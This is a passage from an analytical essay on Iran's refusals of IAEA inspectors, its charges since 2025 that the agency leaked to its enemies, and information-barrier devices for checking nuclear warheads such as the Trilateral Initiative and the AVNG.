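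The IAEA expressed regret, asked Iran to reconsider and warned that it would have less flexibility in planning its work. But its spokeswoman said in *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran* (2007) that enough inspectors remained to do the job. In July Iran accepted five new inspectors, bringing the total to 219, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2007). If nothing else on the list had changed, the 38 refused inspectors were about 15% of roughly 250 names. The agency reported in August that it could still verify that Iran had not diverted its declared nuclear material.

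In 2010 the dispute was about what two inspectors had reported. Crail (2010) explains in *IAEA, Iran Clash on Inspections Report* that inspectors visiting a research laboratory in January learned, presumably from its technicians, that Iran was studying pyroprocessing, a way of producing uranium metal that could be useful for weapons. When inspectors returned in April, the equipment was gone. The IAEA described this in its report of 31 May. Iran denied both the research and the removal of equipment. On 10 June, the day after the Security Council adopted another resolution against it, Iran objected to the two inspectors because of what it called "false and wrong statements" in the report.

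Outsiders cannot determine what was in the laboratory. Iran told the IAEA that the project there was a study of how a uranium compound behaves in an ionic liquid, and that the experiments had not begun. Both sides seem to have agreed that there was an electrochemical project but disagreed about its nature and how far it had got. In *Inspectors in Iran* (2010), the IAEA said that its report was fully accurate and that it had full confidence in the inspectors' impartiality. The head of Iran's nuclear programme, Ali Akbar Salehi, also alleged that information had been leaked, according to AFP's *Iran bars two UN nuclear inspectors* (2010).

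A week before removing the two inspectors, Iran had announced a broader policy, which the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010) quotes. If confidential information from inspections leaked "in any way", Iran's first reaction would be to withdraw the designation of the relevant inspectors. The IAEA's reports go to every government on its Board, and journalists have often obtained them. Inspectors could therefore lose their posts over leaks by people they did not control, such as a diplomat in Vienna who showed somebody a document.

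The Associated Press (2010) reported that Iran had by then refused more than 40 inspectors in four years, and that some Western members of the Board argued this breached the agreement. The American ambassador told the Board that barring inspectors "because they report accurately" was unprecedented and met the test for referral. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of 118 developing countries that includes Iran, replied that a state does not owe the agency a justification. Iran's ambassador said Iran had accepted 150 inspectors and that only about ten were usually in the country. The agreement allowed either side to call on arbitrators, but a former IAEA safeguards official told Crail that they would probably not find the removals unlawful. He thought the director general could only use his reports to draw attention to Iran's bad faith.

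The former official was probably right about the law, since Article 9 does not exclude any ground for objecting. But the 2010 removals did more damage to the inspectorate than the loss of those inspectors alone. They created a form of politicization, even if nobody ever alters a report, because an inspector who wants to keep working in Iran now has reason to soften an awkward observation, and a director general who wants to keep a good team there has reason to let her.

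According to an Iranian memo described in Middle East Eye's *Iran says atomic inspector 'sneaked out to WC' to hide explosive traces*, an IAEA inspector tested positive for traces of explosives when she arrived at the Natanz enrichment plant on 28 October 2019. Iran alleged in the memo that she went to the toilet while waiting for a further search and no longer tested positive when she came back, and that checks of the toilet and its pipes then produced "alarming signals". Iran kept her out of the plant and asked the IAEA to remove her from its list of inspectors for Iran. She left the country on 30 October.

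The IAEA said it disagreed with Iran's account and that preventing an inspector from leaving a country was unacceptable. Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharibabadi, denied that anyone had detained the inspector, according to Space Daily, although Reuters had reported that Iran seized her travel documents. He also cited past attempts to sabotage Iran's nuclear sites. Those attempts gave the guards a reason to take an alarm seriously, but the News Tribune noted that nitrates, which can be made into explosives, are also a common fertiliser. The agency gave no public details, so it is impossible to say whether the inspector had done anything wrong. Removing one person after a security alarm is a fairly ordinary use of the veto, but the veto gives a state no power to hold anyone, so stopping her from going home, if Iran did so, went beyond it.

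### September 2023

In January 2023 an IAEA inspector noticed that Iran had made a subtle but substantial undeclared change to a cascade, a linked group of centrifuges that enriches uranium. The change had caused enrichment to spike to 83.7%, a record for Iran and close to the roughly 90% needed for weapons. According to Voice of America's *Iran's Barring of Inspectors Is Serious Blow to IAEA's Work, Grossi Says* (2023), which carries a Reuters report, the inspector was a Russian enrichment expert. Numerous diplomats told Reuters that Iran removed the expert from its list of inspectors later that year.

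In mid-September the United States, Britain, France and Germany led a call at the Board for Iran to cooperate immediately, partly over uranium traces at undeclared sites. On 14 September 63 member states signed a statement of concern. The same day, the three European governments announced that they would keep sanctions due to end in October under the 2015 nuclear deal, as World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations* reports. Two days later Iran told the IAEA it was withdrawing the designation of several more inspectors.

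The agency's director general replied the same day in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (Grossi, 2023). He said these inspectors had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants. Counting the earlier removal, Iran had excluded about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. Grossi conceded that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" the decision, but he called it "disproportionate and unprecedented" and said it would directly and severely affect inspections.

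The IAEA would not say how many people Iran had removed. One diplomat told Reuters that there were eight in the September group, all French or German, and that the team was left with a single enrichment expert. Dawn (2023) reported that, according to a Vienna-based diplomat, Iran had removed every French and German member and the team already had no Americans or Britons. The Iranian news agency Tasnim also identified the inspectors as French and German in *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*. The nationalities are fairly secure because both Iranian and diplomatic sources gave them. The figure of eight comes from unnamed diplomats, although others gave a similar estimate.

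More than 100 inspectors were still assigned to Iran after its 2023 decision, so it had removed less than a tenth of the list. In 2007 it removed nearly five times as many people, and a diplomat openly linked those bans to the policies of the inspectors' governments. Grossi had a stronger case for calling the 2023 decision unprecedented if he meant the amount of expertise Iran removed with one letter.

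Iran's foreign ministry described the move as a response to "political abuses" by the three European governments and the United States, according to AFP's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Its spokesman, Nasser Kanani, accused them of using the Board for their own purposes. Davenport's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* (2023) reports that the following month Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the inspectors themselves had "politically oriented agendas". Kanani's explanation fits the timing and the inspectors' nationalities much better than Eslami's, and it does not require any inspector to have misbehaved. It also amounts to admitting that Iran was punishing international officials for what their governments had done.

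Iran may also have wanted fewer inspectors who could understand what they saw in its centrifuge halls. Its earlier removal of the Russian expert supports this, because that inspector had caught the undeclared change and Kanani's complaint was not about Russia. But few countries have people with this expertise, as a senior diplomat told Reuters. A ban on French and German nationals would have deprived the agency of much of its knowledge of enrichment whatever Iran intended, so the choice of names does not prove the motive.

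In November Grossi called the removals a "very serious blow". The agency could still keep basic accounts of Iran's uranium. That month it reported that the stock enriched to 60% had grown by nearly seven kilograms, to 128 kilograms. Such accounting relies on measurement and records, and many inspectors can do it, but only someone who knows the plant is likely to notice that its operators have reconnected a cascade.

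The Western response was slow. Four governments demanded an immediate reversal in the *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2023) and promised to respond after further reports from Grossi. The agency then called Iran's stance "extreme and unjustified" in a confidential report seen by AFP, but the Board took no action in November. The Board called on Iran to reverse the removals on 5 June 2024, nearly nine months after they happened (IAEA, 2024). Relations became much worse after the strikes on Iran in 2025.

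### An illustration: striking ten names out of thirty

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a state has accepted 30 inspectors, 10 of whom understand enrichment, and then withdraws its acceptance of those 10.

Share of staff lost = 10 ÷ 30 = 33%

Share of enrichment expertise lost = 10 ÷ 10 = 100%

If the state had picked ten names at random, it would have removed three or four of the ten experts on average, and the chance of removing all ten would have been about one in 30 million. Which inspectors a state refuses can therefore reveal more than how many it refuses. But if eight of the ten experts came from two countries, a state angry with those governments could remove most of the expertise without intending to.

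The agency then has to propose alternatives. Suppose it proposes ten accountants and chemists, and the state accepts them within 30 days. The list is back to 30 names and the state can say it has cooperated, but nobody on the list understands enrichment. If the agency can find only four more enrichment experts worldwide, the state can keep them all out with four more refusals. The shortage in 2023 was about this severe. A senior diplomat told Reuters that probably fewer than five other people had the right knowledge, and that the countries that employ such people are reluctant to release them.

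Leaving one expert on the list is better than leaving none, but perhaps not by much. Under Iran's agreement, the agency must normally give notice of an inspection and name the inspectors. At plants that handle uranium enriched above 5%, it must give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine visit. Iran can therefore see in advance whether the only expert is coming, whereas with ten in rotation it would have to assume that any team might notice a modified cascade. The agreement allows the agency to make some routine visits unannounced, which helps, but one expert can make only a limited number of them.

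### Who benefits from the veto

The American eavesdropping through UNSCOM is the best argument for letting states refuse individual inspectors. A state in Iraq's position would be foolish to leave all the vetting to the inspectorate. IAEA inspectors are the agency's own officials. As at UNMOVIC, this reduces the risk of spying but does not remove it.

It also makes sense to let a state refuse an inspector without explanation, because its evidence might be an intercepted call or a source inside a foreign service, and it would lose either by revealing it. A quiet refusal usually does the inspectorate little harm, since someone else can do the work. Being able to refuse quietly may also determine whether a state accepts inspections at all. In the earlier formula, the veto lowers p, the state's estimate of the chance of a leak.

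But the veto is a rather poor tool for catching spies. The state learns an official's name, nationality, qualifications and grade, and unless its own intelligence service knows more, it can screen people only by nationality and expertise. A competent foreign intelligence service would recruit an inspector from a country that the state does not suspect. The veto also does nothing to stop spies among the headquarters staff who read the reports.

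A state that wants to hide something gets much more out of the list of inspectors' qualifications. It can see exactly whom to fear, and it can legally refuse them without admitting why. Three of Iran's four rounds of refusals came within weeks of a hostile vote or statement by other governments. In the fourth, Iran did allege a specific danger from a specific person. Fear of spies can explain only a small part of what Iran did, though the record does not show that the fear was false.

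### Possible limits

A cap on the number of refusals is the simplest reform, but it would have worked badly on Iran's record. A limit of 10% of its list in any year would have stopped Iran from removing the 38 inspectors in 2007, when the agency coped, but would have let it remove all eight in 2023, when the agency lost most of its enrichment experts. A cap for each specialism would be better. In the illustration, if the state could remove only two of the ten enrichment experts in a year, it could still remove a suspected spy at once, and the agency would have time to train replacements. The agency would have to certify the experts, though, and a suspicious state would accuse it of certifying everyone it wanted to protect.

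Requiring a state to give reasons for refusing an inspector would matter only if somebody could rule on them. Iran or its officials gave a reason in all four cases, and in 2010 the IAEA rejected the reason but did not get the two inspectors back. A panel could hear reasons in confidence and reject some kinds outright, such as objections to the content of an accurate report or to a vote by the inspector's government. That would have covered what Iranian officials said in 2007 and 2023. But a state that knew the rules would allege espionage instead. The panel would then have to choose between accepting claims it could not check and forcing a state to let in someone it called a spy, and innocent inspectors would face more accusations of spying.

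The most promising limit would let a state remove one or two inspectors immediately and without explanation, but delay any further removal from the same specialism until the state had accepted someone of equal skill. A state could then no longer get incompetent inspectors by refusing names, and an honest state would lose little, since it wants competent inspectors who are not spies. The rule fails if there is nobody else to send, and in 2023 there were probably too few enrichment experts to replace the eight. The agency would need to train more of them, from more countries, before relying on the rule. It could start without anyone's permission, but governments would have to let their specialists go.

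Changing the rules is much harder, because Iran's agreement can be amended only with Iran's consent, and other states could also refuse to give up a right they already have. The Board could take the smaller step of announcing in advance what it will treat as impeding inspections, such as the loss of half the inspectors qualified for a particular kind of plant. Iran might dispute that reading of Article 9, but the director general would have a clear threshold for referring a case. In 2023 he could describe the damage but had no agreed threshold for judging it.

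## Iran and the IAEA since 2025: charges of passing secrets to enemies

Since 2025 Iran has objected more to what the IAEA does with its inspectors' findings than to particular inspectors. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the day after the agency's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. Days before the first attack, an Iranian intelligence source accused the agency of giving Israel the names of nuclear scientists. Iranian officials have since accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of serving Iran's enemies, and described his reports as preparation for war. They have published no proof of a secret leak. But inspections could help an attacker even if nothing leaked, because the agency openly reports its findings to a Board on which the United States sits.

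### From the Board's finding to a second war

The finding concerned old nuclear work at places Iran had never declared. In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. According to a summary of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency judged that all three sites had been part of a structured secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June the Board resolved that Iran's repeated failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance.

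Grossi's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), gives the fullest chronology of what followed. Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors for their safety at the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi answered that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

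The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating, according to Murphy's Reuters report *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran has not said what happened to its enriched uranium. Before the war it held 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%. Grossi said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, but that it did not mean Iran had a weapon, according to NDTV's *UN Watchdog Unable To Verify Iran's Near Weapons-Grade Uranium Stock In Months*.

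Diplomats made several attempts to restore access. On 9 September 2025 Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Grossi told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November (IAEA 2025), but they had not returned to the bombed ones. On 20 November the Board adopted another resolution, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Iranian officials had already called the agreement void, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

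In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without information and access it could not conclude that all the declared material remained in peaceful use. Iran replied on 2 February that attacks and threats had made normal inspections impossible. Commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. In February Grossi advised on verification at indirect US-Iranian talks in Geneva. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, hitting several nuclear sites, and the agency stopped its inspections a second time.

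In June 2026, President Trump and his Iranian counterpart signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site, under IAEA supervision, as part of a final deal. Vice President Vance announced that inspectors would return, but Iran's foreign ministry said the next day that it had no plans to let them into the bombed sites, according to an AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

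On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026) called it the first such referral in 20 years. Grossi told the Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). He also offered to revise the Cairo agreement and to take Iran's legitimate security concerns into account. Iran answered on 3 November that inspections could not return to normal while Trump was openly threatening to bomb its nuclear sites.

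At the start of December Iran and the agency were still far from agreement. In the previous quarter the agency had inspected only one plant, the undamaged Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported that the agency had never visited a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran first told it about shortly before the 2025 war. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi had told the Board that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates international law, but Iran wants the agency to condemn these attacks specifically.

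### What the agency must keep secret

Article 5 of Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and any other confidential information it learns through inspections. The agency may not pass this information to any outside state, organisation or person. It may give specific information to its Board and to employees who need it for safeguards work, but only as far as the agency needs to do its job. If Iran considers a plant's design especially sensitive, it can ask inspectors to study the drawings in Iran so that no copy goes to Vienna. The agency's statute also forbids staff to reveal confidential information they learn through their work.

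The agency keeps even some procedural documents secret. Grossi described the Cairo agreement to the Board only in general terms because a document that implements safeguards "is not a public one", he said in a statement published by the IAEA (2025).

The exception for the Board matters because Grossi's quarterly reports go to the Board, and the agency also circulates them to its other members, including Israel. Drawings, camera footage and inspectors' notes can stay inside the agency. Since November 2025, Grossi has also sent his reports on Iran to the Security Council. The reports are marked "For official use only", but they often leak, and Tabnak printed one itself. Even if every IAEA employee keeps every promise, Iran should assume that anything in the reports will reach Israel.

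In June 2025 Grossi complained that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents some years earlier. This weakens Iran's standing to complain about leaks, but it also makes the fear of leaks more reasonable, because if Iranian intelligence could get the agency's papers, Israeli intelligence might too.

### Israeli intelligence and the seized archive

The IAEA's statute asks member states to give it any information they think would be helpful, which includes intelligence. In 2018, according to The Express Tribune, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced that Israeli agents had seized a huge archive of Iranian nuclear documents. Israel shared material from the archive with the agency. Later that year, Netanyahu publicly identified Turquzabad as the site of a secret nuclear warehouse.

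Iran considers this source illegitimate. In *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* (2025), Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna complained that the main assessments in the May 2025 report were "entirely derived" from Israeli claims. The mission said the "third party" behind the documents was an enemy that had sabotaged Iranian sites and assassinated Iranian nuclear scientists. It argued the agency should rely only on verified sources.

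The agency could hardly detect a hidden programme if it ignored everything a hostile government told it, since a state's enemies have the most reason to look for one. But it needs to check what they supply. At Turquzabad and Varamin, inspectors took samples and found uranium particles. Iran accepts in its note that the particles were there and blames sabotage, so the assessment cannot have come entirely from Israeli documents. According to the same note, the agency also matched particles from Turquzabad to material at a Tehran laboratory, though Iran objects that it never received the data. Iran has published no evidence that saboteurs planted the particles. They could in theory have done so, but planting particles that matched the laboratory's material would have been harder.

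The agency's case is weaker at a fourth location, Marivan, where it relied partly on photographs that Iran says came from Israel. The photographs were said to show neutron detectors for weapons work. Iran said they were not authentic and that the buildings had been used for mining. Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because the photographs are secret and neither the agency nor the government that supplied them has reason to publish them.

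Israeli analysts can also work out which of their tips were right when Grossi reports which sites inspectors visited and what they found, even if the agency never answers Israel's questions directly. Blix's rule that UNMOVIC should receive intelligence but not give any out had much the same gap.

### Scientists' names and secret sites

The allegation that the IAEA leaked scientists' names appeared in June 2025, a few days before the war. Iran's intelligence ministry said it had stolen thousands of documents from Israel. The Iranian news agency Fars cited an unnamed intelligence source as saying the documents showed that the IAEA had secretly passed Iran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence. According to the Russian state news agency TASS, the source also said the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.

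The documents that Iran then released do not support these claims. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster, reported that Tasnim, a news outlet close to the Revolutionary Guards, showed emails in Hebrew and a letter in which Israel's ambassador to the IAEA asked Grossi for a meeting. The letter dates from 2016, three years before Grossi became director general. Other emails, between the ambassador and an Israeli academic with an address at an American university, were about panel discussions on nuclear topics. None of the published documents, as Iran International described them, contains a scientist's name passed to Israel or a letter from Iran to the IAEA.

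Grossi suggested that the stolen files probably concerned Soreq, an Israeli research centre that the IAEA inspects, according to JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*. That would explain correspondence between Israel and the agency, but it does not answer the charge about the scientists. Israel also had other ways to learn their names, since a 2007 Security Council sanctions resolution had listed several of them, including Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist killed in 2020.

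In September 2025 Iranian television broadcast more of the material, including family photographs of Grossi that the intelligence ministry said it had taken from Israeli files. The ministry said the photographs proved that Israel spied "on everyone", even the head of the IAEA, according to Iran International. AFP could not verify the material, SpaceWar reported. If the photographs came from Israeli files, they would be some evidence against the claim that Grossi was secretly cooperating with Israel, though intelligence services do watch their own partners. They would be more consistent with Israel spying on the agency from outside, which would be just as dangerous for Iran.

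In the same broadcast, the intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, said that Iran had used the stolen documents to hit sensitive sites in Israel during the June war. Iran accuses the IAEA of helping Israel use secret information to hit Iranian sites in a similar way.

Eslami made a more specific accusation in November 2025, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iranian Official Accuses IAEA of Tipping Israel Off About Nuclear Sites* (2025). He said the first nuclear site Israel hit in June was a plant making fuel for a research reactor, and that only the IAEA had known about it. Investigators could test this by comparing the date Iran told the agency about the plant with a list of everyone who saw the information, but Iran has published neither.

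Eslami's claim cannot be literally true, because Iranians built the plant and worked in it. Israel clearly had sources inside Iran. In a letter to Grossi on the first day of the war, the Iranian government (2025) wrote that Israel had attacked senior military officials as well as scientists and nuclear sites. Inspectors have no reason to know where to find senior officers, so Israel must have learned that elsewhere, and it may have learned about the fuel plant in the same way. A successful strike is therefore poor evidence of a leak from the IAEA, though a leak remains possible.

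### Grossi and Iran's enemies

In November 2026 Eslami told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi himself had "become one of our enemies" and was relaying information to them, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). The report mentions no document, date or recipient, and the IAEA did not immediately respond.

If Eslami meant that Grossi secretly gives Washington inspection data, he offered no evidence. But the remark could also describe what Grossi does openly. He reports Iran's uranium stock to a Board that includes the United States, briefs the Security Council, and attended the talks in Geneva. Iran knew about all this, and its safeguards agreement allows the reports to the Board.

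Iran has a better case when it points out that Grossi was running for UN secretary-general while reporting on Iran, as the Iranian agency Mehr News did in *غروسي يتخذ موقفًا ضد إيران من جديد*. The United States can veto any candidate for that post, so Grossi had a personal reason to avoid angering Washington. But Russia and China can also veto candidates, and both opposed the September referral. The candidacy is a conflict of interest that the Board could have asked him to avoid, but it does not show that he altered any report.

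### Reports as grounds for war

Iran's third charge is that the IAEA's reporting helps justify war, which it could do without any leak. On 11 September 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, accused Grossi of making the agency a link in a chain from technical reporting to political justification and then to war. The timing is striking, since the Board found Iran in non-compliance one day before Israel attacked in 2025, and the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) is dated 27 February, the day before the second offensive.

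Both dates have ordinary explanations. The Board had requested the first assessment seven months earlier, and its November 2025 resolution required a report before every quarterly meeting, so the February report was due before the March session. Governments also need time to plan a bombing campaign. Trump had reportedly blocked a planned Israeli strike in April 2025, before Grossi delivered his assessment. The Board's finding therefore did not give Israel the idea of attacking, although it may have influenced the date and made the attack easier to justify.

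The Board's resolutions are more political than the inspectors' findings. Russia's delegation argued in its *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (2025) that nothing in Grossi's November report asked the Board for a resolution. Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), said in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that the United States sponsored the June and September 2026 resolutions. So a government that had bombed Iran's nuclear sites was leading the demand that Iran let inspectors into them. Any state in Iran's position would struggle to see that process as neutral, even if the agency's measurements were perfect.

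Najafi told the Board that the agency was telling a half-truth when it blamed Iran for not cooperating but ignored the attacks that, he said, had caused the problem. He also said that in 2015 the Board had closed its inquiry into Iran's past nuclear work. Grossi replied in October that the recent resolutions dealt with a different matter, the undeclared material the agency had identified since 2020. France, Germany and Britain called his work "professional, independent and impartial" in their *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025). Their praise is not independent evidence, since they helped lead the pressure on Iran.

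There is no public evidence that a government dictated the content or timing of an IAEA report. Iran has shown that its enemies can use a sound report, and the IAEA cannot prevent that without withholding findings from the governments that rely on it.

### Is Iran using the charges to hide something?

In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that Grossi saw no technical reason why inspectors could not return to the bombed sites. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial in the American newspaper The Jewish Press, lists the reasons Iran has given over time for restricting inspections, from the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal to the demand for a condemnation, and calls them pretexts. It argues that openness would be Iran's surest protection against attack.

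The editorial is right that Iran's explanations have shifted. Najafi told the Board that Iran had not suspended its safeguards obligations but was unable to perform them, though Iran's president had signed a law suspending cooperation 14 months earlier. He relied on international law about treaties that become impossible to carry out. That argument is reasonable for a collapsed tunnel during a war, and the agency itself had withdrawn its inspectors because of the danger. It is much weaker for undamaged plants, because inspectors worked at many of them in the autumn of 2025. Iran also excluded enrichment experts in 2023, well before anyone bombed its enrichment plants.

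But the editorial gets the sequence wrong when it says that Iran's refusal to account for its highly enriched uranium helped cause the strikes. The four governments themselves describe the stock as "previously verified", and the agency lost track of it because of the first war. Inspectors were regularly visiting the main enrichment plants when Israel and the United States bombed them. According to the agency, Iran was hiding the truth about its past, but its openness about these plants did not protect them.

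The best evidence of deliberate concealment comes from Tasnim. In June 2026 it urged the government not to admit inspectors because "nuclear ambiguity" was one of the things holding the Americans back, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian IAEA interactions to continue, Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesperson says*. Tasnim wrote that Washington did not know where the enriched uranium was and that inspectors would help it complete its spying. Tasnim does not speak for the foreign ministry, which said the same day that dealings with the agency would continue. But the argument fits Iran's decision to admit inspectors to Bushehr, where they learn little that an attacker would want, while keeping them away from the uranium.

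Western governments can read the passage as an admission that Iran is deliberately hiding nuclear material, which safeguards exist to prevent. Iranian officials can answer that they are hiding it to protect it from bombing. Both can be true, as with Saddam's palaces, and the refusal alone does not show whether Iran also wants to keep the option of building a weapon.

### How an authorised report can help an attacker

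The Board's November 2025 resolution asked Grossi to report the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment level of Iran's enriched uranium, and to list the country's centrifuges. Inspectors need this information to check that nothing is missing, but an air force planning another strike would want most of it too. Iran says it has no guarantee that the United States will not use inspectors' information to choose new targets, according to the Iranian outlet ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*.

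Some invented numbers show how much the location could matter. Suppose the uranium is in one of four tunnels, and an attacker doesn't know which one and has enough heavy bombs for only one tunnel. A strike on the right tunnel would have an 80% chance of destroying the uranium.

Chance of success without the report = 1/4 × 80% = 20%

Chance of success with the report = 80%

The strike is four times as likely to succeed, even though the inspector has measured the uranium honestly and the director general has reported it to the Board as the agreement allows. The calculation assumes that the attacker has no spies or satellites of its own and that Iran leaves the uranium where it is. The difference would be smaller if the attacker had better intelligence or if Iran moved the uranium after each visit.

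The same report could also make an attack less likely by showing that no uranium has gone missing. This would matter more to a government considering a strike because it feared a secret bomb than to one that wanted to destroy the uranium whatever Iran meant to do with it. Events in 2025 fit the second motive better, since the agency was still verifying the stock when the bombing began.

A report reveals much less about sites that everyone already watches. In September 2026 Grossi said that inspectors still had no access to tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near the Natanz enrichment plant, and that satellite images showed new activity there. Trump had already threatened to strike the site that week, and an American research institute had tracked the construction from space. Grossi's remark revealed nothing new about the location, though it may have made a strike easier to justify.

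Under Article 5, the agency may give the Board specific information only as far as its work requires, so Grossi could report that inspectors had found all 440.9 kilograms without saying where. The Board would have to drop its request for locations and trust his inspectors, which some members might refuse to do. The location might still get out, because a satellite could follow the inspectors' cars to the tunnel. And if inspectors found most of the uranium intact after a bombing, the attacker could learn from the total alone that it had missed.

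## Warhead inspections that show the inspector only pass or fail

Even an accurate and authorised inspection report on Iran could contain information that helped an attacker. The problem is worse with a nuclear warhead, because a full set of measurements would reveal much of its design. Since the 1990s, scientists have been working on instruments that examine a warhead and show the inspector only whether it passes. An inspector who used one could tell her government almost nothing beyond that result. Baker wants ways to inspect AI chips that reveal similarly little.

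### What radiation gives away

Plutonium emits gamma rays whose energies differ from one isotope to another, so an inspector with a good detector can work out the mixture of isotopes in a bomb. Plutonium also emits neutrons, and she can estimate its mass by counting those that arrive in bursts. She would learn more by firing neutrons through the warhead and counting how many come out the other side. An inch of steel blocks 44% of fast neutrons and an inch of aluminium 27%, according to Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. An array of detectors behind the warhead would therefore record something like an X-ray of its layers.

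The owner has a legal reason to hide this as well as a military one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire the bomb. Shea argues in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the ban also limits what they may show the IAEA. Even if a government trusted every IAEA inspector, it could not let them read the raw measurements.

### The Trilateral Initiative

Shea ran the IAEA's side of the Trilateral Initiative, a project with the United States and Russia from 1996 to 2002. Both countries had more plutonium than their weapons programmes needed, some of it still in secret shapes, and they wanted the IAEA to confirm that this surplus never went back into weapons. The participants looked for a measurement that could not pick up any secrets but found none, so they turned to an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement inside a sealed enclosure,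 compares it with agreed limits and shows only the outcome.

Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, says the inspection device had to check whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than a minimum mass set for that facility. The participants counted plutonium as weapons-grade if it contained at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. An inspector who saw a green light would learn that the plutonium met this standard, but not by how much.

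An inspector can't tell from these questions whether the object is a warhead, because a plain lump of the right plutonium would also pass. Shea says the participants considered verifying actual warheads but decided that this raised far greater security problems. Their choice suited an agreement about surplus plutonium, but it would leave a large gap in a treaty that limited the number of warheads.

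Shea concedes that pass-or-fail answers also give the IAEA far less information than its ordinary plutonium inspections. An inspector using a device with three lights learns only the answers to the three questions its designers chose. By contrast, the inspector who noticed Iran's altered centrifuges in 2023 was looking at a plant he or she understood, and saw something nobody had thought to ask about.

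By late 2001 Russia and the United States were close to agreeing on a model legal text, but the new Bush and Putin administrations had little interest in it. They declared the work complete in 2002. The final report said no technical problem would stop the IAEA from doing the job. That seems generous, because Mayhew shows that the parties had not settled how the IAEA would confirm that it could trust the equipment, what the inspections would cost, or when plutonium would count as permanently out of military use.

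### A demonstration by video

Scientists at Russia's nuclear laboratory in Sarov carried on and built a working barrier called the AVNG under a contract with their American counterparts, to whom they demonstrated it in June 2009. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes three days of tests. The device had one light for the presence of plutonium, one for the isotope ratio and one for a mass above two kilograms.

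A 3.5-kilogram sample of weapons-grade plutonium turned all three lights green. The operators also tried smaller samples, a lower grade of plutonium and a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lights were correct every time, and the device shut itself down when someone opened a door or cut the power. Russia's Mayak plant, which made the plutonium samples, had also produced a two-kilogram sample with an isotope ratio of 0.10, exactly at both limits. That sample would have been the hardest to judge, but Kondratov and colleagues do not list a measurement of it.

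The Americans sat in a conference room while the AVNG was in a secure area elsewhere on the site. They talked to the operators by telephone and watched the recordings in the afternoon. To make sure the recordings were genuine, they told the operators at particular moments to smile and wave at the camera. Each morning they also handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recordings. These checks were good evidence of when the Russians had made the recordings, but much weaker evidence of what was inside the machine.

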